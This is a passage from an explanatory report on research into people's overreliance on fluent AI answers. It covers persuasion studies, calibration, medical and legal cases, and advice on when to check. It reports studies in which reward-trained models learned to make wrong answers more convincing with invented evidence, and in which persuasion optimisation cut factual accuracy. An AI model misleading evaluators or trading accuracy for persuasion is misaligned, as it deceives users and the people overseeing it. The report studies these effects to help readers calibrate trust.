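The share of correct answers barely changed. When the reward was based on similar arguments, the readers misjudged 58.5 percent of answers, which is worse than chance. They used the full three minutes both before and after the training, so they weren't being lazy.

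Before training, the model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, and readers noticed. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. One reader agreed with a wrong answer because of invented statistics. Its programs also became harder to read, so the students relied on their own simple tests, which faulty programs often passed.

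When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the model became more accurate and its mistakes misled people far less often, so the cause seems to be the imperfect reward rather than this kind of training in general. But the models were small and from 2023, and people with more time might have caught more mistakes.

The experiment showed that wrong answers became better argued, but it also didn't measure hedging, so it doesn't show whether they contained fewer words like "perhaps". The evidence about tone is indirect. Wen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, and a reward that imitates such people's judgments would also favour assertive wording.

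### Persuasion and accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study that later appeared in *Science*, found that some methods of making models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In the study, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models for an average of nine minutes. They rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

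The researchers gave the models one of eight persuasion strategies. Providing facts and evidence was the most effective, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. But when a March 2025 version of GPT-4o used this strategy, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent when it used others.

Training had similar effects. The researchers trained a second model on earlier conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind most, then had it choose from at least 12 candidates at each turn. With open models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which differed from the August 2024 version mainly in its post-training, was 3.5 points more persuasive, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

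The falsehoods probably weren't what persuaded people. One model told to make up information made more false claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive. The number of claims mattered more. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion, and models that made more claims tended to get more of them wrong.

Persuasion and accuracy don't always conflict. Among models of different sizes given the same post-training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training models to imitate successful conversations made them more accurate without making them significantly more persuasive. Across the study, 81 percent of claims were accurate.

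A language model did most of the fact-checking, though its ratings agreed closely with professional fact-checkers' ratings on a sample. The participants were paid, and the models had instructions to persuade them, so the accuracy figures don't apply to ordinary questions. Still, the most effective strategy was to give people many specific facts, which readers normally take as a sign that a writer has done the research.

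## How far people rely on fluent answers

Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer that one could have rejected or checked. Researchers usually study it by showing people a model's answers, some of them wrong, and recording which ones they believe or use. In these experiments, people accept many wrong answers, especially long or confidently worded ones. They also ignore good advice, so not all their mistakes come from trusting the model too much.

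### Readers' confidence and the model's

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*) compared readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. For the exam questions, the model's confidence was the probability it gave to the letter of its answer. For the trivia questions, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

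In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with the model's answers and ordinary explanations. They estimated the chance that each answer was right, without seeing the model's confidence.

The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78. The AUROC for readers' confidence was about 0.59 to 0.60, not far above chance. So most of what the models' confidence showed about which answers were doubtful didn't reach the readers. People who thought they knew a subject well weren't clearly better at judging the answers.

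On the exam questions, readers also thought the models were right more often than they were, partly because the researchers had deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-3.5 therefore got only 55 percent right and PaLM2 got 50 percent, and someone used to easier questions could reasonably have expected more. The choice of questions wouldn't explain why readers had so much trouble telling the right answers from the wrong ones.

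Steyvers and colleagues suggest one reason the explanations did not reflect the models' uncertainty. Once an answer is in the text, the most likely continuation is an explanation that supports it, even if the answer was only slightly more likely than the alternatives.

A second experiment, with another 179 people, varied the wording and length of the explanations. Some began with "I am sure", others with "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words, and its short ones 34. The shortest responses, at about nine words, gave only the answer and the level of certainty.

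Readers were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. But the long explanations didn't help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Readers' AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The wording also had a strong effect, which suggests that a model could help readers by sounding unsure when its confidence is low. Steyvers and colleagues tested this by reusing only those ratings from the second experiment where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with a low probability. In these ratings, readers' confidence was closer to the models' true accuracy and better at separating right answers from wrong ones than with ordinary explanations.

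However, the participants' own answers didn't improve. On the exam questions, they also had to choose an answer themselves, and they chose the model's 82 percent of the time. On the questions where they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time and the model was right 39 percent of the time. They knew little about the subjects, so they could doubt an answer without knowing a better one. Outside an experiment, a reader with the same doubt could look up the answer.

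### Confident wording in four languages

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, had people choose between relying on an AI's answer and looking it up. For each of French, German and Japanese, they recruited 45 bilingual speakers of that language and English. Every participant saw 60 difficult geography questions, such as what the capital of Kiribati is, and half of the questions were in English. Participants saw only the opening of the AI's answer to each question, such as "I think it's", before choosing.

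When the opening expressed strong certainty, people relied on the answer 65 percent of the time, averaged across the four languages. That isn't necessarily too often. If confident answers are nearly always right, looking them all up would waste time. Rathi and colleagues therefore combined this figure with the share of confident answers that are wrong:

overreliance risk = share of confident answers people rely on × share of confident answers that are wrong

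To estimate the second share, how often confident answers are wrong, they gave three models 7,494 exam questions in each language and prompted them to express certainty or doubt. In English, 11 percent of GPT-4o's confident answers were wrong, and people relied on 66 percent of confident answers. Multiplying the two gives a risk of about 7 percent. The table compares GPT-4o with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

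| Language | Confident answers people relied on | GPT-4o: confident answers that were wrong | GPT-4o: risk | Llama 8B: confident answers that were wrong | Llama 8B: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7% | 38% | 25% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 9% | 63% | 34% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 10% | 77% | 48% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 12% | 70% | 55% |
| Average | 65% | 14% | 9% | 62% | 40% |

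The risks for both models are calculated from the same reliance figures, because participants saw only openings and didn't know which model had written them. The difference between 9 and 40 percent comes entirely from how often each model was wrong when it sounded certain.

The formula assumes that people rely on a confident answer just as often when it is wrong as when it is right. This had to be true in the quiz, because nobody saw the answers themselves. People who read full answers will reject at least the absurd ones. The formula also combines people's behaviour on geography questions with models' mistakes on exam questions, so the risk is a rough estimate, not a count of people who were misled.

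GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese, where 59 percent of its expressions of certainty were weak ones, such as "I think". This didn't protect Japanese speakers. Participants relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English, probably because hedges are so common in Japanese that they carry less information.

Rathi and colleagues cite earlier research which found that language models seldom state how certain they are unless a prompt asks them to. In that research, people relied on plain statements even more than on ones that began with words like "definitely". People can therefore come to trust an ordinary chatbot answer that contains no words expressing confidence.

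### Doctors with faulty advice

Experts don't always avoid overreliance, even though their knowledge should make mistakes easier to notice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases.

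NEJM Clinician reported that about 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. Three reviewers, who didn't know which group a physician was in, then scored the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians with error-free suggestions averaged 84.9 percent, and those whose suggestions contained planted errors averaged 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases in the first group and 76.1 percent in the second.

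These averages include the three cases in which both groups had good advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the physicians lost about twice as much on those cases as they did on average.

The trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better alone. A system that gave seriously wrong advice in half of all cases would also be unusually bad. Accuracy ratings and similar cues can reduce the harm. They raised scores by 7.6 points in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial with ChatGPT-5.1.

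Physicians resisted bad advice better in a larger study led by Orson Xu of Columbia University, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. The explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13 percent when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21 percent when the AI was wrong.

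If both figures use the same scale, the explanations help laypeople on average when the AI is right more than about 62 percent of the time (21/34). A tool could easily be that accurate and still mislead many of the people who get a wrong answer.

The physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI argued convincingly for a wrong diagnosis. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Xu's explanation is that experts can compare an argument with what they already know, while beginners may treat the argument itself as part of the evidence.

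But physicians were also more likely to defer if they saw the AI's suggestion before making their own judgement. This may explain part of the difference between the two studies. The physicians in Pakistan chose when to consult ChatGPT, and some may have read its suggestion before thinking much about the case.

### The public with medical questions

Members of the public may not get a correct answer from a model even if it can produce one. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 British adults to imagine they had the symptoms in a written scenario. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly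 a search engine or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, their output included at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People who used the same models named one in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high as those of people with a model. Participants with a model chose the right course of action less than 44.2 percent of the time, about as often as the control group. The models alone averaged 56.3 percent.

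Much of the loss occurred before the models gave any advice. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 percent of all conversations, far less often than when they had the full scenario.

Many users then failed to pick out the correct suggestion. Models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were relevant. Users listed an average of 1.3 conditions in their final answers, of which 39 percent were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

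The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. The second person could not have known that slightly different wording would have produced the correct advice.

Some participants trusted the models for poor reasons. One explained a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another participant, by contrast, deliberately held back a detail to test the model's suggestions. But many people left out correct suggestions, so overreliance can't fully explain the poor results. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. People with real symptoms might also describe them more carefully than people acting out a scenario.

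### Invented court cases

Courts provide the best-documented examples of overreliance outside the laboratory. In June 2023, a federal court in New York ruled on *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a lawyer had submitted case law that ChatGPT had invented. The case is in Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods in legal filings.

In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark dispute in the same court, the defendant's lawyer kept relying on unchecked text even after warnings. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes the two rulings. In June 2025, the lawyer filed a brief that cited 60 cases, 14 of which didn't exist. When Judge Katherine Polk Failla ordered him to explain, his response contained another false citation. While the matter was still pending, he filed another brief citing another invented case.

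The lawyer later told the court that he had found cases through an internet search and then put the first brief through three rounds of AI review. He never checked the citations himself, although he admitted he had access to legal research tools through a bar library. A model that reviews a brief without looking up the cases can assess only whether the citations look right, and invented citations usually do. The AI review may still have felt to him like checking.

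In February 2026, Failla entered a default judgment against the lawyer's client, which lost without a decision on the merits of its defence. She wrote that the lawyer "has not, and apparently cannot, learn from his mistakes", according to Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* (2026). In October, she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 for the work of the opposing lawyer who had exposed the citations. Failla objected to his refusal to verify the results, not to the use of AI for legal research and writing.

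Charlotin's database had about 712 decisions in December 2025, about 90 percent of them from that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). By 23 November 2026, he had identified 2,334 cases (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

The total is still growing, but new cases have become less frequent. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He had recorded 117 for the fourth quarter by late November. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. That is a fair judgement of how common the problem is, because courts handle a vast number of filings. But the database can include only falsehoods that somebody noticed, and some recent ones may not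 have been noticed yet.

### Why a false citation looks right

The form of a citation follows strict rules, but its content doesn't. One real case cited in the *Flycatcher* ruling is *Park v. Kim*, 91 F.4th 610 (2d Cir. 2024). The citation refers to a 2024 decision of the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, found at page 610 in volume 91 of the fourth series of the *Federal Reporter*.

A language model can learn the format of a case citation thoroughly, but which case begins on page 610 of volume 91 is an arbitrary fact, like a birthday. If a model wrote 640 instead of 610, the citation would look just as good.

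A person who cites a case by volume and page number has usually seen it, and a lawyer who invents a case risks their career. Readers don't have these reasons to trust a citation from a language model.

In November 2026, the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer for two years from representing people before it, as Legal Cheek reported in *European Court of Human Rights bans lawyer over fake cases* (2026). Some of the cases cited in her AI-drafted submissions didn't exist. She also cited invented paragraphs in real judgments, and real cases that were irrelevant or directly contradicted her argument. Someone who checked only that the judgments existed would have missed the errors in citations to real cases.

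People can overlook errors in fluent answers even when their task is to look for them. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) asked evaluators to assess answers from several chatbots over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features, and plausible citations made errors in the content harder to notice.

Court filings are unusual because an opposing lawyer has a strong reason to look up every case. An office report or a student's essay may never have a reader with such a reason to check its references. The number of court cases is therefore weak evidence of how often people accept invented references elsewhere.

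### How people work when they catch mistakes

Some people do read a model's answers critically, and they behave visibly differently from people who rely on them too much. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the mouse and keyboard activity of 77 people as they worked with a GPT-4 chatbot. The participants ranked items by usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had told the chatbot to include plausible errors and to defend them if asked. They measured overreliance by how far these errors affected the participants' finished work.

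In the trip-planning task, people who relied heavily on the chatbot often copied and pasted five or six times a minute, usually whole paragraphs. Those who relied on it less pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text afterwards. Similarly, in the article summaries, some people pasted long passages while others rewrote particular parts of the text.

People with low overreliance also tended to read the task carefully first. Several said that they had an outline or some ideas of their own before they used the chatbot's answers. In the ranking task, they typically read the chatbot's answer and then ranked the items themselves. One asked what conditions on the moon were like and how each item might help, then used that information to rank the items. People with high overreliance returned to the chatbot's answer for each item.

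Participants in one group with high overreliance paused for a long time, asked the chatbot a question and still accepted what it wrote. The chatbot had instructions to defend its errors, so when people asked it for reasons, it gave further false ones.

These patterns are correlations, and some come from small groups. The hesitation pattern, for example, comes from a group of nine. Careful editing may help people find errors, but people who already know more about a subject may also edit more. The study therefore can't show that people would make fewer mistakes if they copied less.

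### Distrust of correct answers

People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. About 75 percent of studies on the subject have found it, according to Medical Economics. People override a program's advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are, and experts such as physicians do so most. This research covers algorithms in general, so the percentage may not apply to chatbots.

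Some evidence suggests the same problem occurs with language models, however. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians with a language model were only marginally better at diagnosis than physicians without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

The same person can trust a model both too much and too little. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and a reader who can't tell them apart rejects a quarter of them. On average, the reader rejects 20 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and still accepts 15 mistakes. Rejecting more answers would reduce the mistakes, but unless the reader learns which answers to doubt, it would also discard four right answers for every wrong one.

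It is also unclear how often people doubt an answer and use it anyway. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research relevant to chatbots that companies, hospitals and other organisations provide. It distinguishes skepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). Somebody may doubt an answer but not have time to check it, or check it and miss the error.

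Nearly all the studies Blanchard and colleagues reviewed measured reliance, but few directly measured whether people had doubts or checked anything. So when people in a study used wrong answers, it is often unclear whether they were gullible, busy or bad at checking. None of the studies varied the topic to see whether people are more careful with medical guidance than with product information, for example. Blanchard and colleagues also found no adequate evidence on whether people examine an organisation's chatbot less critically than an ordinary search or another source.

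Courts and tribunals have had to decide who is responsible for checking a chatbot's answers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its website chatbot was a separate entity and held the airline responsible for the chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the site. Lawyers who file invented cases remain responsible for them, because courts treat verification as part of a lawyer's job.

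## When to trust an answer and when to check it

Appropriate reliance means accepting a model's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones, so refusing to believe anything a chatbot writes is also a mistake. A 1997 classification by Parasuraman and Riley, cited by Ibrahim and colleagues, treats relying on a machine too much ("misuse") and relying on it too little ("disuse") as opposite failures. Someone who rejects every answer from a model that is right 95 times in 100 avoids 5 mistakes but loses 95 right answers.

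General advice to be sceptical doesn't help much here, because a user who doubts an answer still has to decide whether to use it, check it or do without it.

### Better evidence than fluency

If the model hasn't looked anything up, the kind of claim is a good guide to how likely it is to be right. A user can ask whether a very well-read person could plausibly answer from memory. Such a person could explain how vaccines work, but probably couldn't give the page number of a quotation or the population of a village in 1931.

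When a model uses search, the user can check whether the linked page supports a claim, rather than having to work out whether the claim is true. This often takes under a minute. A sentence such as "I have verified this" is no substitute for checking the page, because it is also generated text, like Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim to have carried the 1.

Some results can be tested directly. A user can run a program, substitute a solution back into its equation, or try a spreadsheet formula on a row whose total they already know. These tests work equally well whether the answer came from a weak model or a strong one, so the user doesn't need to know how good the model is.

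When an answer is hard to test, the next best evidence is the system's record on similar tasks, but the tasks have to be very similar. GPT-4, for example, was much better at decoding a cipher with a shift of 13 than one with a shift of 12. Lin adds that a record applies to the whole system, including its search, tools and instructions, so a model's score with search is weak evidence of how well it would do without search.

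Users can also keep their own records of the answers they check, but they need to check many to learn much. A system with a 14 percent error rate would still get 20 answers in a row right about one time in 20. Finding no mistakes in 20 answers is therefore good evidence that a system isn't wrong half the time, but weak evidence that it is right 99 percent of the time.

The harm a mistake could do matters as much as its likelihood. Checking a drug dose is more important than checking a film recommendation, because a wrong dose can kill someone and a bad film only wastes an evening.

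### When a check is worth the time

If *p* is the chance that an answer is wrong, *C* is what an unnoticed mistake would cost, and *k* is the cost of checking, then a check is worthwhile when:

*p* × *C* > *k*

Suppose an answer has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, a mistake would take 100 minutes to fix, and checking takes 3 minutes. Without the check, the user would spend an average of 0.05 × 100 = 5 minutes fixing mistakes, so the user should check. The break-even point is a 3 percent chance of error. At 2 percent, the average would be only 2 minutes, and the user would do better to accept the answer.

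Nobody knows the chance of error exactly, but a rough range is often enough to decide whether to check. A user who thinks the chance is between 5 and 20 percent would make the same decision anywhere in that range, because all of it is above the 3 percent threshold.

The formula applies only if the check always finds the mistake. In this example, a check that finds only half of all mistakes takes 3 minutes and saves an average of 2.5, so it isn't worth doing. Rereading a fluent answer to see whether it sounds right is probably this kind of check.

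The more claims an answer makes, the more likely it is that at least one is wrong. If an answer contains 20 independent claims, each with a 95 percent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36 percent. A 5 percent error rate per claim is realistic, since OpenAI found that 4.5 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's claims in everyday use were incorrect. For a 95 percent chance that all 20 claims are right, each would need about a 99.7 percent chance of being right.

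Claims in real answers aren't fully independent. If a model confuses two people with the same name, for example, everything it writes about them may be wrong, and its next answer may contain no mistakes. When errors cluster like this, more than 36 percent of answers are completely right, though the average is still one wrong claim per answer.

Readers seldom need all 20 claims. If a decision depends on three of them, the chance that all three are right is about 86 percent before any checking. At three minutes per claim, checking those three takes 9 minutes, while checking all 20 takes an hour.

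### Four requests

A current model will almost always name a country's capital correctly, and most people can use the answer without checking. The main exception is a recent change. Kazakhstan renamed its capital from Astana to Nur-Sultan in 2019 and changed it back in 2022, so a model whose training text ended in 2021 would confidently give the wrong name. Somebody printing a thousand maps should look it up, because a mistake would be expensive and the check takes seconds.

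*An obscure person's birthday.* If the model answers without searching the web, a user should treat the date as a guess, however precise it is. If the model does search, the user should open the source page and check that it is about the right person, since somebody better known may have the same name. If no source turns up, "unknown" is a better entry in a family tree than a plausible date, because relatives may copy the date into their own trees.

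A user can check a program by running it, but the check is only as good as the tests. Suppose a model writes a program to identify leap years, and it accepts every year divisible by four. The program passes tests on 2023, 2024 and 2028 but fails on 1900, which wasn't a leap year because century years count only if they are divisible by 400. A user who chooses awkward cases like this before reading the code is less likely to test only what the program already does well. Ordinary tests can also miss security holes, which Ibrahim and colleagues list among the dangers of accepting generated code. A script that renames holiday photographs needs less scrutiny than one that handles customers' passwords, though the user should still run it on copies first.

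To check a legal citation, a lawyer has to find the case in a legal database, read the cited passage, and confirm that it supports the argument and that no later court has overruled the case. By the formula, this is clearly worth doing. Even if only one citation in a thousand were false, a penalty like the $38,877.59 in *Flycatcher* would make each unchecked citation cost about $39 on average. That would pay for nearly eight minutes of checking at $300 an hour, before counting the harm to the client.

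### Phrases that express doubt

A chatbot could help users decide what to check by sounding unsure about its weaker answers. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested how people respond to such expressions of doubt. They gave 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Most participants also saw a fictional AI search engine's answers, which were adapted from real Microsoft Copilot responses and were wrong half the time.

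People who saw the answers without expressions of doubt got 64 percent of the questions right. A second group got 73 percent right after seeing the same answers with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" at the start of half of them. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance.

People without the AI got 74 percent right, at least as many as any of these groups, and took less time than people who saw the AI's answers with no phrases expressing doubt. Nearly all the people without the AI searched the internet, while few in that other group did.

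Seeing the AI's answer raised people's accuracy from 78 to 89 percent when the AI was right and lowered it from 65 to 33 percent when it was wrong. By these figures, access to the AI would improve accuracy overall if the AI were right more than about 75 percent of the time. This AI was wrong half the time, which is unusually bad, so the results don't mean that people are generally better off without AI.

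The researchers placed the doubt phrases at random, so the phrases carried no information about which answers were wrong. They helped because people were accepting too many answers. In the group that saw "I'm not sure", a doubt phrase raised people's accuracy from 44 to 52 percent when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 92 to 89 percent when the AI was right. If these effects held, random doubt would help only when more than about a quarter of the answers were wrong. With a system that was wrong 5 percent of the time, it would lower accuracy by about two points. A more accurate system therefore needs to express doubt selectively, and Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that readers benefit when the wording matches the model's confidence.

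Doubt phrases also made people less willing to use the system, lowering their ratings from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. One participant complained that the AI was too "non-committal" to trust. Companies that want people to keep using their chatbots may therefore have a reason to avoid such phrases, even when the phrases would make users more accurate.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

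In an experiment with 308 people, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that explanations mostly made people agree with a model's answer, whether or not it was right (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*). Links to sources were better at helping people spot wrong answers.

Each participant answered eight two-option factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They saw a chatbot's answer to each, and half of those answers were wrong. The last column of the table averages participants' published scores on the questions the chatbot got right and those it got wrong.

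| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | People's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When nothing was added to the answers, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. That makes the scores low but doesn't affect the comparison between the rows. Sources were the only addition that made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the drop in wrong answers accepted.

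Even with sources, people agreed with 68 percent of the wrong answers. One reason is that 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When people opened one, they answered correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent when they didn't. People who clicked may have been more careful in general, so the links may not explain the whole difference. The sources in the study were real and relevant, which users can't count on elsewhere.

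Three of the chatbot's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves, and none of the 12 right ones did. One of the three claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People agreed with 83 percent of the consistent wrong answers and 70 percent of the contradictory ones.

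Looking for contradictions is therefore a quick check that catches some mistakes. But three-quarters of the wrong explanations contained no contradiction, and most people accepted the contradictory answers anyway. Readers are more likely to notice a problem if they do the arithmetic themselves.

A citation can also make an answer more convincing without supporting it. Sohn, Hong and Park (2025), in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, gave people trivia answers with links that were either relevant or clearly unrelated. When the answers expressed no doubt, people accepted 63 percent of those with relevant links and 60 percent of those with unrelated ones. Adding "I'm not sure" raised the share of links they opened from 30 to 70 percent.

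This pilot study had only six participants, and its figures are hard to reconcile. If they are right, people who didn't open the link accepted nearly every answer with an unrelated link but only about 62 percent of answers with a relevant one, although they had no way to tell the two apart. It is plausible that doubt encourages people to open links, but this needs a much larger test.

### Asking again

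A user can ask the same question twice and compare the answers, which would have exposed DeepSeek-V3's guesses at Kalai's birthday.

Kalai and colleagues tested this method on SimpleQA. When GPT-5 gave an answer, it was right about 53 percent of the time. When the researchers kept only the answers that agreed on two attempts, about 75 percent were right. Roughly four-fifths of the discarded answers were wrong, so disagreement was a good reason for doubt. Agreement was weaker evidence that an answer was right, since a model that has learned a common misconception can repeat it every time. It was especially weak for Claude Opus 4.5, whose matching answers were wrong 37 percent of the time.

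That experiment compared the answers automatically, so it doesn't show how well people would compare them. How people ask also matters. Kim and colleagues note that models often change their answers when challenged. If a user writes "Are you sure?" and the model changes its answer, the user has learned little, because the first answer may have been right. Repeating the question in a new chat, without mentioning the first answer or the one the user hopes for, makes the second answer less dependent on the first.

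A second model can provide another answer, but two models trained on much of the same text may make the same mistakes. Asking again is most useful for identifying answers to distrust. To confirm an important answer, a user still needs a source or a test.

### Thinking before reading the answer

People may catch more mistakes if they form their own view first, as Xu's study of skin diagnoses suggested.

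Lin describes two trials of doctors using AI for diagnosis. In the first, from 2024, access to GPT-4 made little difference to doctors' diagnostic reasoning. The later trial used the same cases and scoring, but the doctor and the AI each assessed the case separately, and the AI then wrote a synthesis of the two assessments. Doctors scored between 82 and 85 percent with this procedure, compared with 75 percent using conventional resources.

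The improvement may have come from the synthesis as well as from the separate judgements, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of thinking first. It does show that people can get more from an AI system by changing how they work with it.

Software can also require some thought before it reveals an answer, for example by asking for the user's own answer first or adding a delay. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think*, a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues that predates ChatGPT, found that they can reduce overreliance on AI. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, the study also found that people who enjoy demanding thought less are more likely to rely too much on AI. The people who most need these measures may therefore be the most likely to click past them.

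Thinking first helps most when the user knows something about the subject. For example, someone who estimates that a kitchen will need about 20 square metres of tiles can more easily notice if a chatbot recommends 200. Guessing an obscure poet's birthday doesn't help someone who has no idea when it is.

### What the public believes chatbots do

Most Americans know that chatbots can be wrong. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. Seventy-four percent agreed that an AI's answer might be wrong even when it is definitive, and 53 percent had seen an AI give a wrong answer that sounded real. Only 9 percent thought that an AI connected to the internet would never make things up.

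Some respondents still had misplaced confidence in AI. Eighteen percent agreed that AI will always tell the truth if the prompt is well written, and another 31 percent neither agreed nor disagreed. About a quarter thought that generative AI can distinguish true from false.

People seem to know less about where the answers come from. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) describes a survey that asked what an AI is doing when it responds to a prompt. Of the respondents, 45 percent thought the AI was looking up the exact answer in a database. Only 28 percent chose the option the survey counted as correct, "guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned".

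Someone who pictures a language model as a database has little reason to expect it to invent a person's birthday, because a database with no entry for the date returns nothing. That picture is partly right for chatbots that search the web, but the model still writes the answer and can misreport what it found. The supposedly correct option accurately describes how a model produces text, but it doesn't explain why a model is more likely to be right about the capital of France than about a stranger's birthday.

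### Whether descriptions change trust

Bender and Inie argue that human-like language about AI encourages misplaced trust, but the evidence from experiments is mixed. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024), which Bender also worked on, 954 people read pitches for pairs of fictional products, such as two health apps or two self-driving vehicles. One pitch in each pair described the system in human-like terms, such as "knows" or "decides", and the other used mechanical language. People then chose the product they would trust more, or the one they thought would give better results.

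Overall, participants were no more likely to choose the product with the human-like description, but the results varied with the product and the type of wording. In the first of two rounds, when participants chose which product they would trust for their own use, about 57 percent of their choices were for the one described with words for thinking. Those products were recommendation systems and personal assistants, so the preference may not apply to others. Participants also never used the products, and what people say they would trust may differ from what they rely on.

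Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, measured both what people believed and what they did. They made three videos about language models, each under five minutes long. One presented the models as machines and explained how they generate text, one presented them as tools for particular tasks, and one presented them as companions. Some participants watched no video.

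In the first experiment, with 470 people, the companion video led people to attribute more thought and feeling to language models, but it didn't make them trust the answers more. On a seven-point scale, trust was highest after the tool video, at 4.77, and lowest after the companion video, at 4.31.

In the second experiment, 604 people answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot that was right half the time. They agreed with its answers about 75 percent of the time, whichever video they had seen, if any. So a short explanation of how the models work didn't make people more cautious in general.

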